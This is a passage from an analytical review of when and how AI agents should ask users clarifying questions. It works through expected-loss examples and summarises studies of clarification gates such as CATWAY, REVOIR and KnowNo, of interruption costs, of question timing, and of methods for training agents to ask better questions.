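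Real answers are less reliable. If the user's answer points to the right reading only 90% of the time, an agent that follows it still has a 10% chance of a mistake. If each mistake is a loss of 20, the expected loss is 2. The value of the question therefore falls from 6 to 4, which still makes it well worth asking.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to software that offers help unprompted. LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook, read each email the user opened and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

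Suppose the losses are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Response | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill it in | 0 | 4 | 4 × (1 − p) |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 × p |

LookOut should do nothing if p is below 1/3, ask if p is between 1/3 and 3/4, and fill in the appointment if p is above 3/4. If the penalty for asking is 2 instead of 1, asking is never the best choice. LookOut should then do nothing if p is below 4/7 and fill in the appointment if p is above it.

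The thresholds also shift with the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted appointment window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, and less annoying on a large screen, where it covers less. Doing nothing does more harm when a user who wants help is in a hurry. LookOut had default values for these factors, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

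### When a draft can replace a question

The best action doesn't always match the most likely interpretation of an instruction. Suppose a user tells an agent to "finalize" an email, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance the user wants it sent and a 30% chance the user only wants it saved. Sending it by mistake would do 20 units of harm, while saving it by mistake would do only 1, because the user can just reply "send it".

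| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Send the email | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| Ask | 1 |
| Save it and say that it hasn't been sent | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |

Saving the email as a draft is the best choice, even though the user probably wants it sent. The user then has to reply only if the agent guessed wrong, rather than every time the agent asks a question.

Checking a draft also takes effort. If r is that effort, m is the probability that the draft needs correcting and k is the effort of correcting it, a draft is better than a question when r + m × k < c. In the example, r was zero. If r is 0.5, the total rises to 1.2 and asking is slightly better.

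LookOut used drafts this way. It displayed the appointment it had filled in, and the user could edit it before saving. If it couldn't work out the day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. When the software is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but getting it right, because this still gives the user a head start and leaves less to undo.

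### Thresholds from a table of losses

In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) built a gate that makes such decisions for robots. Before the robot acts, the gate estimates the probabilities that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. It then uses this table to choose the response with the lowest expected loss.

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
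| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the instruction is either clear, with probability p, or ambiguous, with probability 1 − p. Acting then loses 5 × (1 − p) on average, and asking loses p. The robot should therefore act only if 5 × (1 − p) < p, which means p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If an unneeded question loses 2 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 5/7. If the instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should act only if p is above 18/19, or about 95%.

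If a mistake has a penalty of 5 and a question has a penalty of 1, the formula in the worked example gives a threshold of 4/5, while CATWAY's table gives 5/6. They differ because the table assigns no penalty to asking about an ambiguous instruction, on the grounds that the question was justified. But the user still has to answer it, so 4/5 is arguably the better threshold if the penalty is meant to represent the user's time.

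The table also sets a penalty of 5 for acting on any ambiguous instruction. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous in a workshop with three types of bolt, and the penalty is the same however well the robot can predict which type the user wants. CATWAY therefore checks whether an instruction is clear enough to follow, but it doesn't compare individual readings.

A language model classifies the instruction ten times and then rates its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical model fitted to 432 household instructions combines these results to estimate the probabilities. Derner then tested the gate, without further adjustment, on other household instructions and in two new settings, a factory workstation and an indoor delivery robot. Derner also tested it on TRUST-NAV, a set of smart-home navigation instructions by other researchers.

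The tests took place in November 2026 and used three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. The models made decisions about written instructions, but no robot carried out the instructions.

| Average loss per instruction | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Model told the losses and asked to choose | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
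| Agent with no gate | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Model asked to choose, without the losses | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

Each test compared CATWAY with three alternatives across six model set-ups, giving 18 comparisons. CATWAY's loss was significantly lower in all 18 on household instructions, but in only 9 in the new settings and 10 on TRUST-NAV. Against a model that was simply given the losses, it was significantly better in two of six comparisons in the new settings and two of six on TRUST-NAV, a modest improvement for eleven model calls per decision instead of one. It was never significantly worse than any of the three alternatives.

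CATWAY also had advantages over the alternatives. It had learned from labelled household instructions, and it was scored on the same losses it was designed to minimise. Derner chose it from 120 variants using only the training data, but had seen test results before deciding which variants to consider.

CATWAY followed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model. This explains little of its advantage, because the models that chose without knowing the losses followed an unsafe instruction only once in 852 attempts. CATWAY carried out 72% of the clear household instructions at once, compared with 92% for those models. Its extra hesitation is worthwhile if an unneeded question has a loss of 1 and acting on an ambiguous instruction has a loss of 5, but a user who hates interruptions might prefer the other models.

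### Estimating the value of a question

CATWAY treats all clarification questions alike. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model estimate the value of particular questions. Their method, from January 2026, works like this:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It considers a few questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes and no.
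3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each goal would answer, and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer.
4. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost. If no question is worth its cost, the agent acts.

In tests, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to guess an animal, diagnose an illness, choose a flight and shop from an incomplete request. A correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10.

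In one pair of examples, each question carried a penalty of 0.05 points. In the first, a model that had to keep asking until it was 90% confident took 17 questions to answer "alpaca", while the value-of-information agent gave the same answer after about eight. In the second, a diagnosis, the model using the 90% rule stopped after nine questions and got the illness wrong, while the value-of-information agent kept asking and changed its diagnosis. Even if the 90% was accurate, a 10% chance of losing 10 points is an expected loss of 1 point, equal to the penalty for 20 questions, so there was good reason to continue.

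Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each condition. That count is slightly too high. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, for instance, an agent that always used a long fixed list of questions scored 14.40 on the two guessing games, while their method scored 14.14.

The cost of a question made a large difference to Gemini's results on the same games.

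| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

An agent with accurate estimates should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it asks only when it expects to gain. The score of −0.96 therefore suggests that Gemini overestimated how much its questions would help. This error does little damage when asking has little downside.

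### REVOIR

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) introduced REVOIR, which relies less on lists prepared in advance. In the paper's question-answering test, a language model writes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR scales the scores to add up to one and treats them as probabilities. The model also proposes questions, simulates the user's answer under each hypothesis, and rates the response it would give after hearing that answer.

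One test, ADAPT, involves cooking for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk in an omelette. Using Llama 3.1 70B and examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A version of the model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR.

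The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference earned 1, so it can hardly explain why REVOIR asked so few questions. REVOIR seems to have stopped mostly because it predicted no further improvement. Its higher satisfaction rate may also come from keeping separate estimates for different kinds of preference, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found helped substantially. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from deciding well when to ask.

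A test on ambiguous factual questions gives a better comparison, because two of the alternatives used the same kind of hypotheses as REVOIR but asked questions to reduce uncertainty. Uncertainty is a poor guide to the value of asking because it doesn't reflect the stakes. In the worked example, uncertainty is 0.88 bits whether the penalty for a mistake is 2 or 20. With GPT-5.4-mini, the two alternatives gave answers nearly as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

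REVOIR's advantage over ordinary prompting depended on the model. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini seldom asked for clarification, especially when given more time to reason, and its answers were worse. But with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR's calculations gained almost nothing. REVOIR scored 0.544 with 3.95 questions, while an agent that just reasoned step by step scored 0.541 with 3.8.

REVOIR also estimates the value of acting and letting the user correct the result, which is the reasoning behind offering a draft. When the simulated user could correct wrong answers, REVOIR with Llama 3.1 8B needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more. To save computation, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at one minus the probability of the most likely hypothesis, or 30% in the worked example. This assumes that users notice nearly every mistake, which is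 reasonable for a wrong answer to a question but less so for a logo eight pixels too wide.

### Promising a success rate

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, took a different approach that doesn't require estimating the harm of a mistake or the bother of a question. Users of their system, KnowNo, choose a success rate, such as 85%, and the robot asks for help often enough to reach it. For example, if a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot might ask which bowl the user means.

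1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. KnowNo keeps the options whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose from those that remain.

The cut-off comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The researchers collect 400 scenarios and label the correct option in each. They score each scenario as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. For a target of 85%, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 341st (401 × 0.85, rounded up). If that score is 0.8, the cut-off is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

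If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 scenarios, its correct option has at least an 85% chance of reaching the cut-off. KnowNo actually uses a slightly lower cut-off, which keeps more options, in case the 400 were unusual. If the user answers correctly, the robot chooses the wrong step only when the right one missed the cut-off.

This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, which is an advantage over the value of information. A worse model just leads to more questions. To reach a target success rate of 85% on kitchen tasks, KnowNo asked for help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% of the time with GPT-3.5. With a simpler rule that treated PaLM 2's probabilities as accurate, the agent had to ask 81% of the time to achieve the same success in planning.

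The guarantee covers the robot's choice of step, but not whether it sees the objects correctly or carries out the step. In the kitchen tests with PaLM 2, the robot chose correctly 87% of the time and completed 76% of the tasks.

KnowNo also does not account for how serious a mistake would be. With a cut-off of 0.2, both readings in the worked example remain, so the robot asks regardless of whether the penalty for a mistake is 2 or 20. With a cut-off of 0.4, it acts in both cases. The 85% is also an average over all scenarios, so the robot could still fail in every scenario with a metal bowl. A user could demand a higher success rate for dangerous tasks, but would then need a separate set of labelled scenarios for them.

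This omission may matter less in practice than it seems. Derner tested a rule similar to KnowNo's on the same data as CATWAY. On household instructions, the rule's average loss was 0.40, compared with 0.28 for CATWAY. The two did not differ significantly in the new settings or on TRUST-NAV.

### Unreliable probabilities

Suppose a wrong guess does 20 units of harm and a question does 1. An agent that is 97% sure of its reading should act. But if such readings are right only 70% of the time, acting does 6 units of harm on average, when asking would have done 1. If a wrong guess did only 2 units of harm, the same overconfidence wouldn't matter, because acting would still be the right choice. Accurate probabilities therefore matter most when mistakes do the most harm, but Dong and colleagues found the models' probabilities less reliable for medical diagnoses than for animals.

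One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In Derner's training data, all ten classifications agreed on 74% to 98% of instructions, depending on the model, so agreement is a weak guide to how sure the model should be. Without its reasoning step, Gemma 4 unanimously classified 199 household test instructions as clear, but 38 of them weren't. Its unanimous "clear" votes were therefore right about 81% of the time, just below the 5/6 (about 83%) needed to act.

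In the new settings, all 42 of Gemma's unanimous votes for "clear" were right. A gate that relied on the vote alone had learned from household data to treat these votes as unreliable, so it asked about all 42 instructions. Its average loss was 0.27, compared with 0.09 when Gemma chose what to do itself. CATWAY avoided this problem because it also used the separate ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

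REVOIR's probabilities may not match how often each reading is right. If two readings score 9 and 3 out of 10, scaling turns the scores into 75% and 25%, but nothing ensures that the first reading is right three times as often as the second. REVOIR also counts a reading twice if the model lists it as two hypotheses with slightly different wording.

### Readings the agent never considers

An agent can assign probabilities only to the readings it has considered. If it doesn't consider that "the same again" could mean 40 pixels, it will give "another 20%" a probability of 1. It will then calculate that asking has no value, however serious a mistake would be. This may be common, since the GPT models in *HiL-Bench* mostly acted on wrong beliefs and showed little sign of noticing a gap.

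The agent could reserve some probability for an interpretation it hasn't listed. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as asking a question, a reserve of just over 5% is enough to justify asking. But a fixed reserve of 6% would make the agent ask before every irreversible action, even when the user's meaning is obvious. The size of the reserve should depend on how often the correct interpretation is missing from the agent's list for similar instructions. KnowNo's "option not listed here" does this to some extent, because it is the correct option in some of the labelled scenarios.

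The wording of the question also matters. If the agent asks "Another 20%, or another 40 pixels?", neither option fits a user who wanted the logo to match another one on the slide. Adding "or something else?" makes it easier for the user to say so.

A related problem is that Dong and colleagues' method and REVOIR both look only one question ahead. Suppose a user says "pay the invoice" and could mean either of two invoices and either of two bank accounts, with all four combinations equally likely. The penalty is 20 for a wrong payment, 5 for leaving the invoice unpaid, and 1 for each question.

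| What the agent knows | Expected loss if it pays | Loss if it doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither detail | 0.75 × 20 = 15 | 5 |
| One detail | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 5 |
| Both details | 0 | 5 |

Either answer alone is worth nothing, because the agent would still leave the invoice unpaid. Both answers together save 5, minus 2 for asking the questions. An agent that evaluates questions one at a time will never ask the first, but it can avoid this problem by asking both in one message.

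### Costs that nobody has measured

Researchers chose the penalties in these experiments rather than measuring them from real users. Derner describes CATWAY's losses as a stated preference, and Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question. In its question-answering test, REVOIR bases the penalty on length. One setting does not penalize agent messages of up to 100 words or user messages of up to 50, but beyond those limits the penalty rises, reaching 1 at twice the limit. A ten-word question therefore carries no penalty in this setting, even if it interrupts an important meeting.

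Rough estimates of how bad a question or a mistake would be are often good enough. In the worked example, the penalty for asking a question could be anything between 0.6 and 6 without changing either decision. An agent that is 70% sure only has to judge whether a mistake would be more than about 3.3 times as bad as a question. This is easy for many actions, such as moving a logo (clearly below that ratio) or sending money to a stranger (clearly above it).

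The hard cases are near the threshold, where a small change in the assumed losses can change which method is best. When Derner halved all the losses for asking, the rule similar to KnowNo's had an average loss of 0.05 in the new settings, compared with 0.09 for CATWAY. Careful calculation does not guarantee a better result. In one experiment, a value-of-information gate did worse than a simple cap on the number of questions.

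## What questions cost the user, and when they come too late

When an agent asks a question, the user has to read it, work out the answer and then return to what they were doing. Reading and answering can be quick. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) found that people using an experimental shopping assistant took about seven seconds per question. The effect of interrupting other work is harder to measure, because it may not show up as lost time.

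### Interrupting someone who is busy

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, interrupted 16 students who were correcting a document, summarising a video or searching the web. At each interruption, the students read a paragraph of news in a full-screen window and picked the best of three headlines. To choose when to interrupt, the researchers had 25 people watch recordings of the tasks and mark where each step began. They predicted that the best time was between steps, such as just after the student had corrected a spelling mistake, and the worst was during a step, such as while the student was typing the correction.

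Annoyance was 56% higher when people were interrupted at the worst moments than at the best, and frustration was 49% higher. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people returned to them, though the log was accurate only to the second. Results for random moments fell in between, but with so few people, the difference between random and best moments was clear only for time pressure.

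In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people play a personnel manager answering emails. In two of the three rounds, someone playing their supervisor phoned or messaged them roughly every two minutes with a question.

| | No questions | Questions about personnel | Questions about other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
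| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People worked faster when someone kept interrupting them, not counting the time spent on the interruptions, and made no more errors. They may have sped up to make up for lost time. They also found the work more stressful and frustrating, so measuring only speed and accuracy would miss the harm the questions did.

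Questions on the same subject as the emails were no less stressful than questions about hot dogs for the company party. So an agent's question may still be stressful even if it concerns the user's own project. However, none of the supervisor's questions was about the email the person was writing at that moment, and a question about the current task might be less stressful.

Everyone in these experiments was busy, but a user who is watching the agent work has no other task to return to. The same question therefore probably disrupts the user less just after they type an instruction than twenty minutes later, when they may have started something else.

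### How many questions people will answer

In the shopping experiment, each person read about an Amazon product and then had to find it by answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to the assistant's questions. After every answer, the assistant showed the 16 most likely products. For 53 people, it used the correct answer whatever they said, while for another 48 it used the answers they gave, including mistakes.

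| | Correct answers used | Own answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, on average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of questions | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 84% | 66% |

People will apparently answer a lot of questions if they can see that their answers help. But the participants were paid for the session, so an agent shouldn't count on eleven answers from someone with other things to do.

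Between 12% and 17% of the shoppers' answers were wrong. In the earlier worked example, a question's value falls from 6 units to 4 when 10% of answers are misleading, and to 3 when 15% are. But the shoppers had to remember a product description they had just read, and users probably make fewer mistakes about what they want.

The quality of the questions matters at least as much as how many there are. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, had 89 people use a search engine that asked questions of varying quality. For someone planning a trip to Bellevue in Washington State, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five options. A middling one was "Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska?", and a poor one was about a Bellevue hospital in New York. Poor questions lowered satisfaction and search performance. A good question afterwards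 partly offset the effect of a poor one, but people did best when the search engine showed only good questions.

In another search experiment, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that even middling questions did harm, so it may be better to ask nothing than to ask a middling question. But *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that clarification helps most when searches are short and ambiguous, as the instructions people type to agents often are.

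### Good questions make people check less

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that found a less obvious drawback of asking questions. In the experiment, 180 people judged an assistant's recommendations on matters such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half got the recommendations immediately, and half first answered two questions that GPT-5 had drafted about their preferences. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, and two of every three broke a requirement stated in the scenario.

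Average satisfaction was 5.3 out of 7 with the questions and 4.9 without, and few people thought that answering took much effort. But people who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 76% of the correct recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% for the others, and 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%.

The extra trust in faulty recommendations arose mostly when the fault lay in a topic the assistant had asked about. Suppose a user needs a lock installed within a week, and the assistant asks whether they would rather install it themselves or pay someone. They choose to do it themselves, and the assistant recommends a lock that is easy to install but takes two weeks to arrive. The question and the fault both concern installation. People accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of fault. When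 the fault lay in a topic the assistant hadn't asked about, they accepted 43%, which is close to the 39% for people who got no questions.

Answering a question may make a topic feel settled, or people may check advice less carefully when it matches their preferences. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Also, nobody in it had to live with the lock, and people might check more carefully when they do. Still, an agent would be wise to check its own work most thoroughly on the points it has asked about, because the user may not check them carefully.

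### Putting a price on a question

If a pointless question does more harm than a useful one, counting questions is a poor way to measure their burden. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, published in October 2026, instead give each question a cost:

cost = 1 + (1 − r ÷ 20) + (1 − v ÷ 10)

Here r is how easy the question is to read and answer (0 to 20), and v is how useful the answer should be (0 to 10). A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rates both. v is high only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up.

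Suppose a customer with only one order wants to exchange a pair of shoes (the scores are illustrative).

| Question | r | v | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which size would you like instead?" | 16 | 8 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| "Please confirm the identifier of the order to which your request pertains." | 10 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 |

To test the formula, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75% of the time. Usefulness alone predicted their choice almost as well, at 74%, while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance, at 57%. Unnecessary questions seem to tire people more than long ones.

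However, the annotators only read these conversations and didn't have to answer any questions. The formula also leaves out whether the user is busy, which made a large difference to annoyance in Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment.

### Limiting the number of questions

Zhang and colleagues then limited how many messages with optional questions an agent could send. They tested eight models on customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, and on finding products on a shopping website. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4.6, Grok 4.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.5 simulated the customers and gave details only when asked. Without a limit, agents sent an average of 2.84 such messages per conversation and earned a task reward of 49.4 out of 100.

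| Limit | Cut in attention cost | Task reward | Share of reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |

The fourth column makes the limits on questions look less harmful than they were, because agents that couldn't ask anything still scored about 35 points. Measured against that baseline, a limit of one question lost half the benefit of asking.

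The savings are also smaller from the customer's point of view. The limit didn't cover identity checks and confirmations that the company's rules required, and there were nearly four of those per conversation. If each counts as one unit, the savings fall to 38%, 27% and 17%. Agents could also put several questions in one message, and they did so 64% of the time when the limit was one.

Agents' questions beyond the first three added only 1.8 points of reward per unit of cost. A user who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of cost is therefore better off with a limit on questions, while a more patient user is better off without one. Just telling agents to ask sparingly cut the cost by only 16%.

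No single limit on questions suits every model, because a limit loses more when the agent asks good questions. On the phone company's tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If one unit of cost is worth three points, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B did best with a limit of two or three, and the other five models did best with a limit of one.

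These results all come from simulated customers, who never lose patience or leave. They also depend on how many details the customer holds back. In a separate set of research tasks, where the simulated user had between 2 and 20 clues, limits of one to eight questions reduced the cost by only 16% and lowered the score by 3.1 points. At three points per unit of cost, this was no better than letting the agent ask freely.

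### Reviewing each question first

Because a limit doesn't determine which questions the agent should ask, Zhang and colleagues added a review in which the same model checks each proposed question before the user sees it. The reviewer uses an exact record of everything the user has said, a summary of progress, and recent tool results. It can approve, rewrite, or block the question.

With the same limits, this saved a further 13% of the attention cost, while average reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9. The review removed 20% of the least useful questions and only 5% of the most useful. Without the stored record and summary, it removed good and bad questions at similar rates, presumably because it had no access to the user's earlier answers.

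On the shopping website, the review wrongly blocked questions such as "What waist size do you need?" because the product page listed the available sizes, even though the list didn't show which size the customer wanted. The researchers then required a specific reason for every block, such as an earlier answer from the customer. In tests with three GPT models, reward on the shopping tasks rose from 40.0 to 45.2. The rule isn't a general fix, because it seemed to hurt performance on the shop's customer-service tasks during development.

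Zhang and colleagues also tried a gate based on the value of information, adapted from Dong and colleagues' method. With the same limits and three GPT models, the gate let through as many questions as the plain limit did, but GPT-5.6 Sol rated the gate's questions 8.8 points less useful out of 100. For the same demand on the user's attention, agents using the gate earned 4.6 fewer points of reward.

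This is only weak evidence against the value of information itself, because the adapted gate estimated how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, not how much it would improve the agent's performance. For the questions the gate approved, its estimates did not correlate with the questions' rated usefulness.

Asking too little was still the larger problem on the shopping website. The customers held back 7.1 requirements on average, and even agents with no limit learned only 31% of them.

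### When the answer comes too late

The value of an answer also depends on when the agent gets it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026), using 84 tasks from *LHAW*, each with one or more details removed. The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, they received the missing information at a fixed point, in a message from the "user" such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

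The researchers set these points at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with the full instruction. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, plus DeepSeek V3.2 on the tool-use tasks (MCP-Atlas), in over 6,000 runs. The table shows the share of cases (one model on one task) in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Cases | Known from the start | Never known | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
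|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 18 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Input, tool use | 28 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Goal, software | 21 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Input, software | 24 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Goal, office work | 65 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

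In the first row, an agent that learned the goal at 10% did almost as well as one that had known it from the start, but by 70% the information was useless. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means after the first action or two.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by commitment. Let V(t) be the value of the information at time t, and C(t) the share of the work that the agent has already committed to a guess. Then

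V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, and without more detail the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When told at 10% that the user wanted CSV, they produced it from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

A missing input is less damaging, because the agent can often find it by exploring. If the user says "the customer database" without naming the table, the agent can search the tables for the customers. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through the task, but the evidence for this is weak. Agents that got the information at 30% or 50% of the way through had a success rate of 0.36, compared with 0.33 for agents that never got it, a difference of about one case in 28.

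Office and software tasks don't fit this pattern. On office tasks, learning the goal made no reliable difference at any point, perhaps because the agents usually failed even with full instructions. On software tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still did much better than agents that never learned it, which contradicts the paper's general claim that information arriving after the halfway point is worse than none. But some of the software tasks took a single action with full instructions, so all five times for revealing the goal were the same moment, which makes late information look better than it is.

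### When agents choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of office tasks in which agents could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing and told them to ask for it. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude 50%.

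The researchers class GPT-5.2 as over-asking, which normally means asking questions whose answers aren't worth the user's effort. That seems unfair, since every task lacked some information and GPT-5.2 asked nothing in almost half of its sessions. It's also unclear how much these models lost by asking late, because the steep decline in the value of clarifying the goal appeared in the tool-use tasks, whereas these models were doing office tasks.

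### An early question, and one in reserve

The results of the two studies can be roughly combined. A good question costs the user 1.4 units, or 4.2 points if a unit is worth three points of reward. On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal raised success by 38 points at 10% of the way through, 10 points at 30%, 4 points at 50% and nothing at 70%. The gain is therefore much larger than the cost at 10% and about equal to it at 50%. The two studies score success differently, so only the large differences mean much.

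If an agent can ask only two or three questions, it should ask about the goal first, before it has done much work. A question is also least likely to interrupt the user then, because they have just sent the instruction and are probably still paying attention. If an input is missing, the agent should look for it first and ask only if it can't find it.

It makes sense for agents to keep a question in reserve rather than ask them all at the start, because some gaps appear only during the work, as they did in *HiL-Bench*. However, neither study tested this. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary when agents asked, and Gulati and colleagues supplied the information without counting any burden on the user.

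Late questions are the most likely to reach a user who has moved on to something else. The agent could hold the question until the user finishes a step in that other work, as Adamczyk and Bailey's results suggest, and meanwhile work on parts of its own task that don't depend on the answer. If all the remaining parts depend on the answer, the agent should ask at once or stop and wait, because carrying on would add to the work it may have to throw away.

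## Teaching agents when and what to ask

Models often guess even when their instructions invite questions, and a likely reason is how developers train them. People compare two replies to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this favours guessing, because a complete answer looks more useful than a question if the rater never sees what the question leads to.

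Their remedy is to rate a reply by how many people eventually get the answer they wanted. Suppose five people ask the same question about "football", three meaning soccer and two meaning American football. An answer about soccer satisfies three of them. If the model asks which sport they mean and then answers each person correctly, it satisfies all five, so the clarifying question gets the higher rating. If the model asks a vague question and still gives everyone an answer about soccer, the two replies tie, and the direct answer is preferred.

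In 2024, with simulated users doing the rating, this method raised the scores of three small models (Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) by 4% to 5% compared with the usual ratings. The result shows that looking ahead helps, but Zhang and colleagues conjecture that human raters prefer presumptuous answers and didn't measure it. *CollabLLM* (2025) extends the idea by simulating several ways the conversation could continue after a reply and scoring the whole conversation.

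### CIGAsk: one reward for each skill

Prompting may not teach an agent when to ask or what to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about company accounts, about 16% of which were ambiguous. The model scored 0.312 out of 1 when it answered immediately, but only 0.177 when it was told to ask first every time. When it could choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on about 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the ambiguous ones.

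Its questions were also vague. In one case, the user wanted a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table had figures for 2018 and 2019. The model asked for more context, the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. Asking "Which period are you asking about?" would have resolved the ambiguity.

CIGAsk, published in September 2026, trains the model to ask better questions through trial and error:

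1. The model first learns the format from about 1,300 example conversations. After this step alone, it never asks anything.
2. It then makes five attempts at each problem and can ask up to three questions per attempt. GPT-4o plays the user and knows what the user meant.
3. A program scores each attempt for the correctness of the final answer, the usefulness of each question and the decision to ask.
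4. Training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely, and the process repeats.

To score usefulness, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer, y, with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | conversation without the reply)

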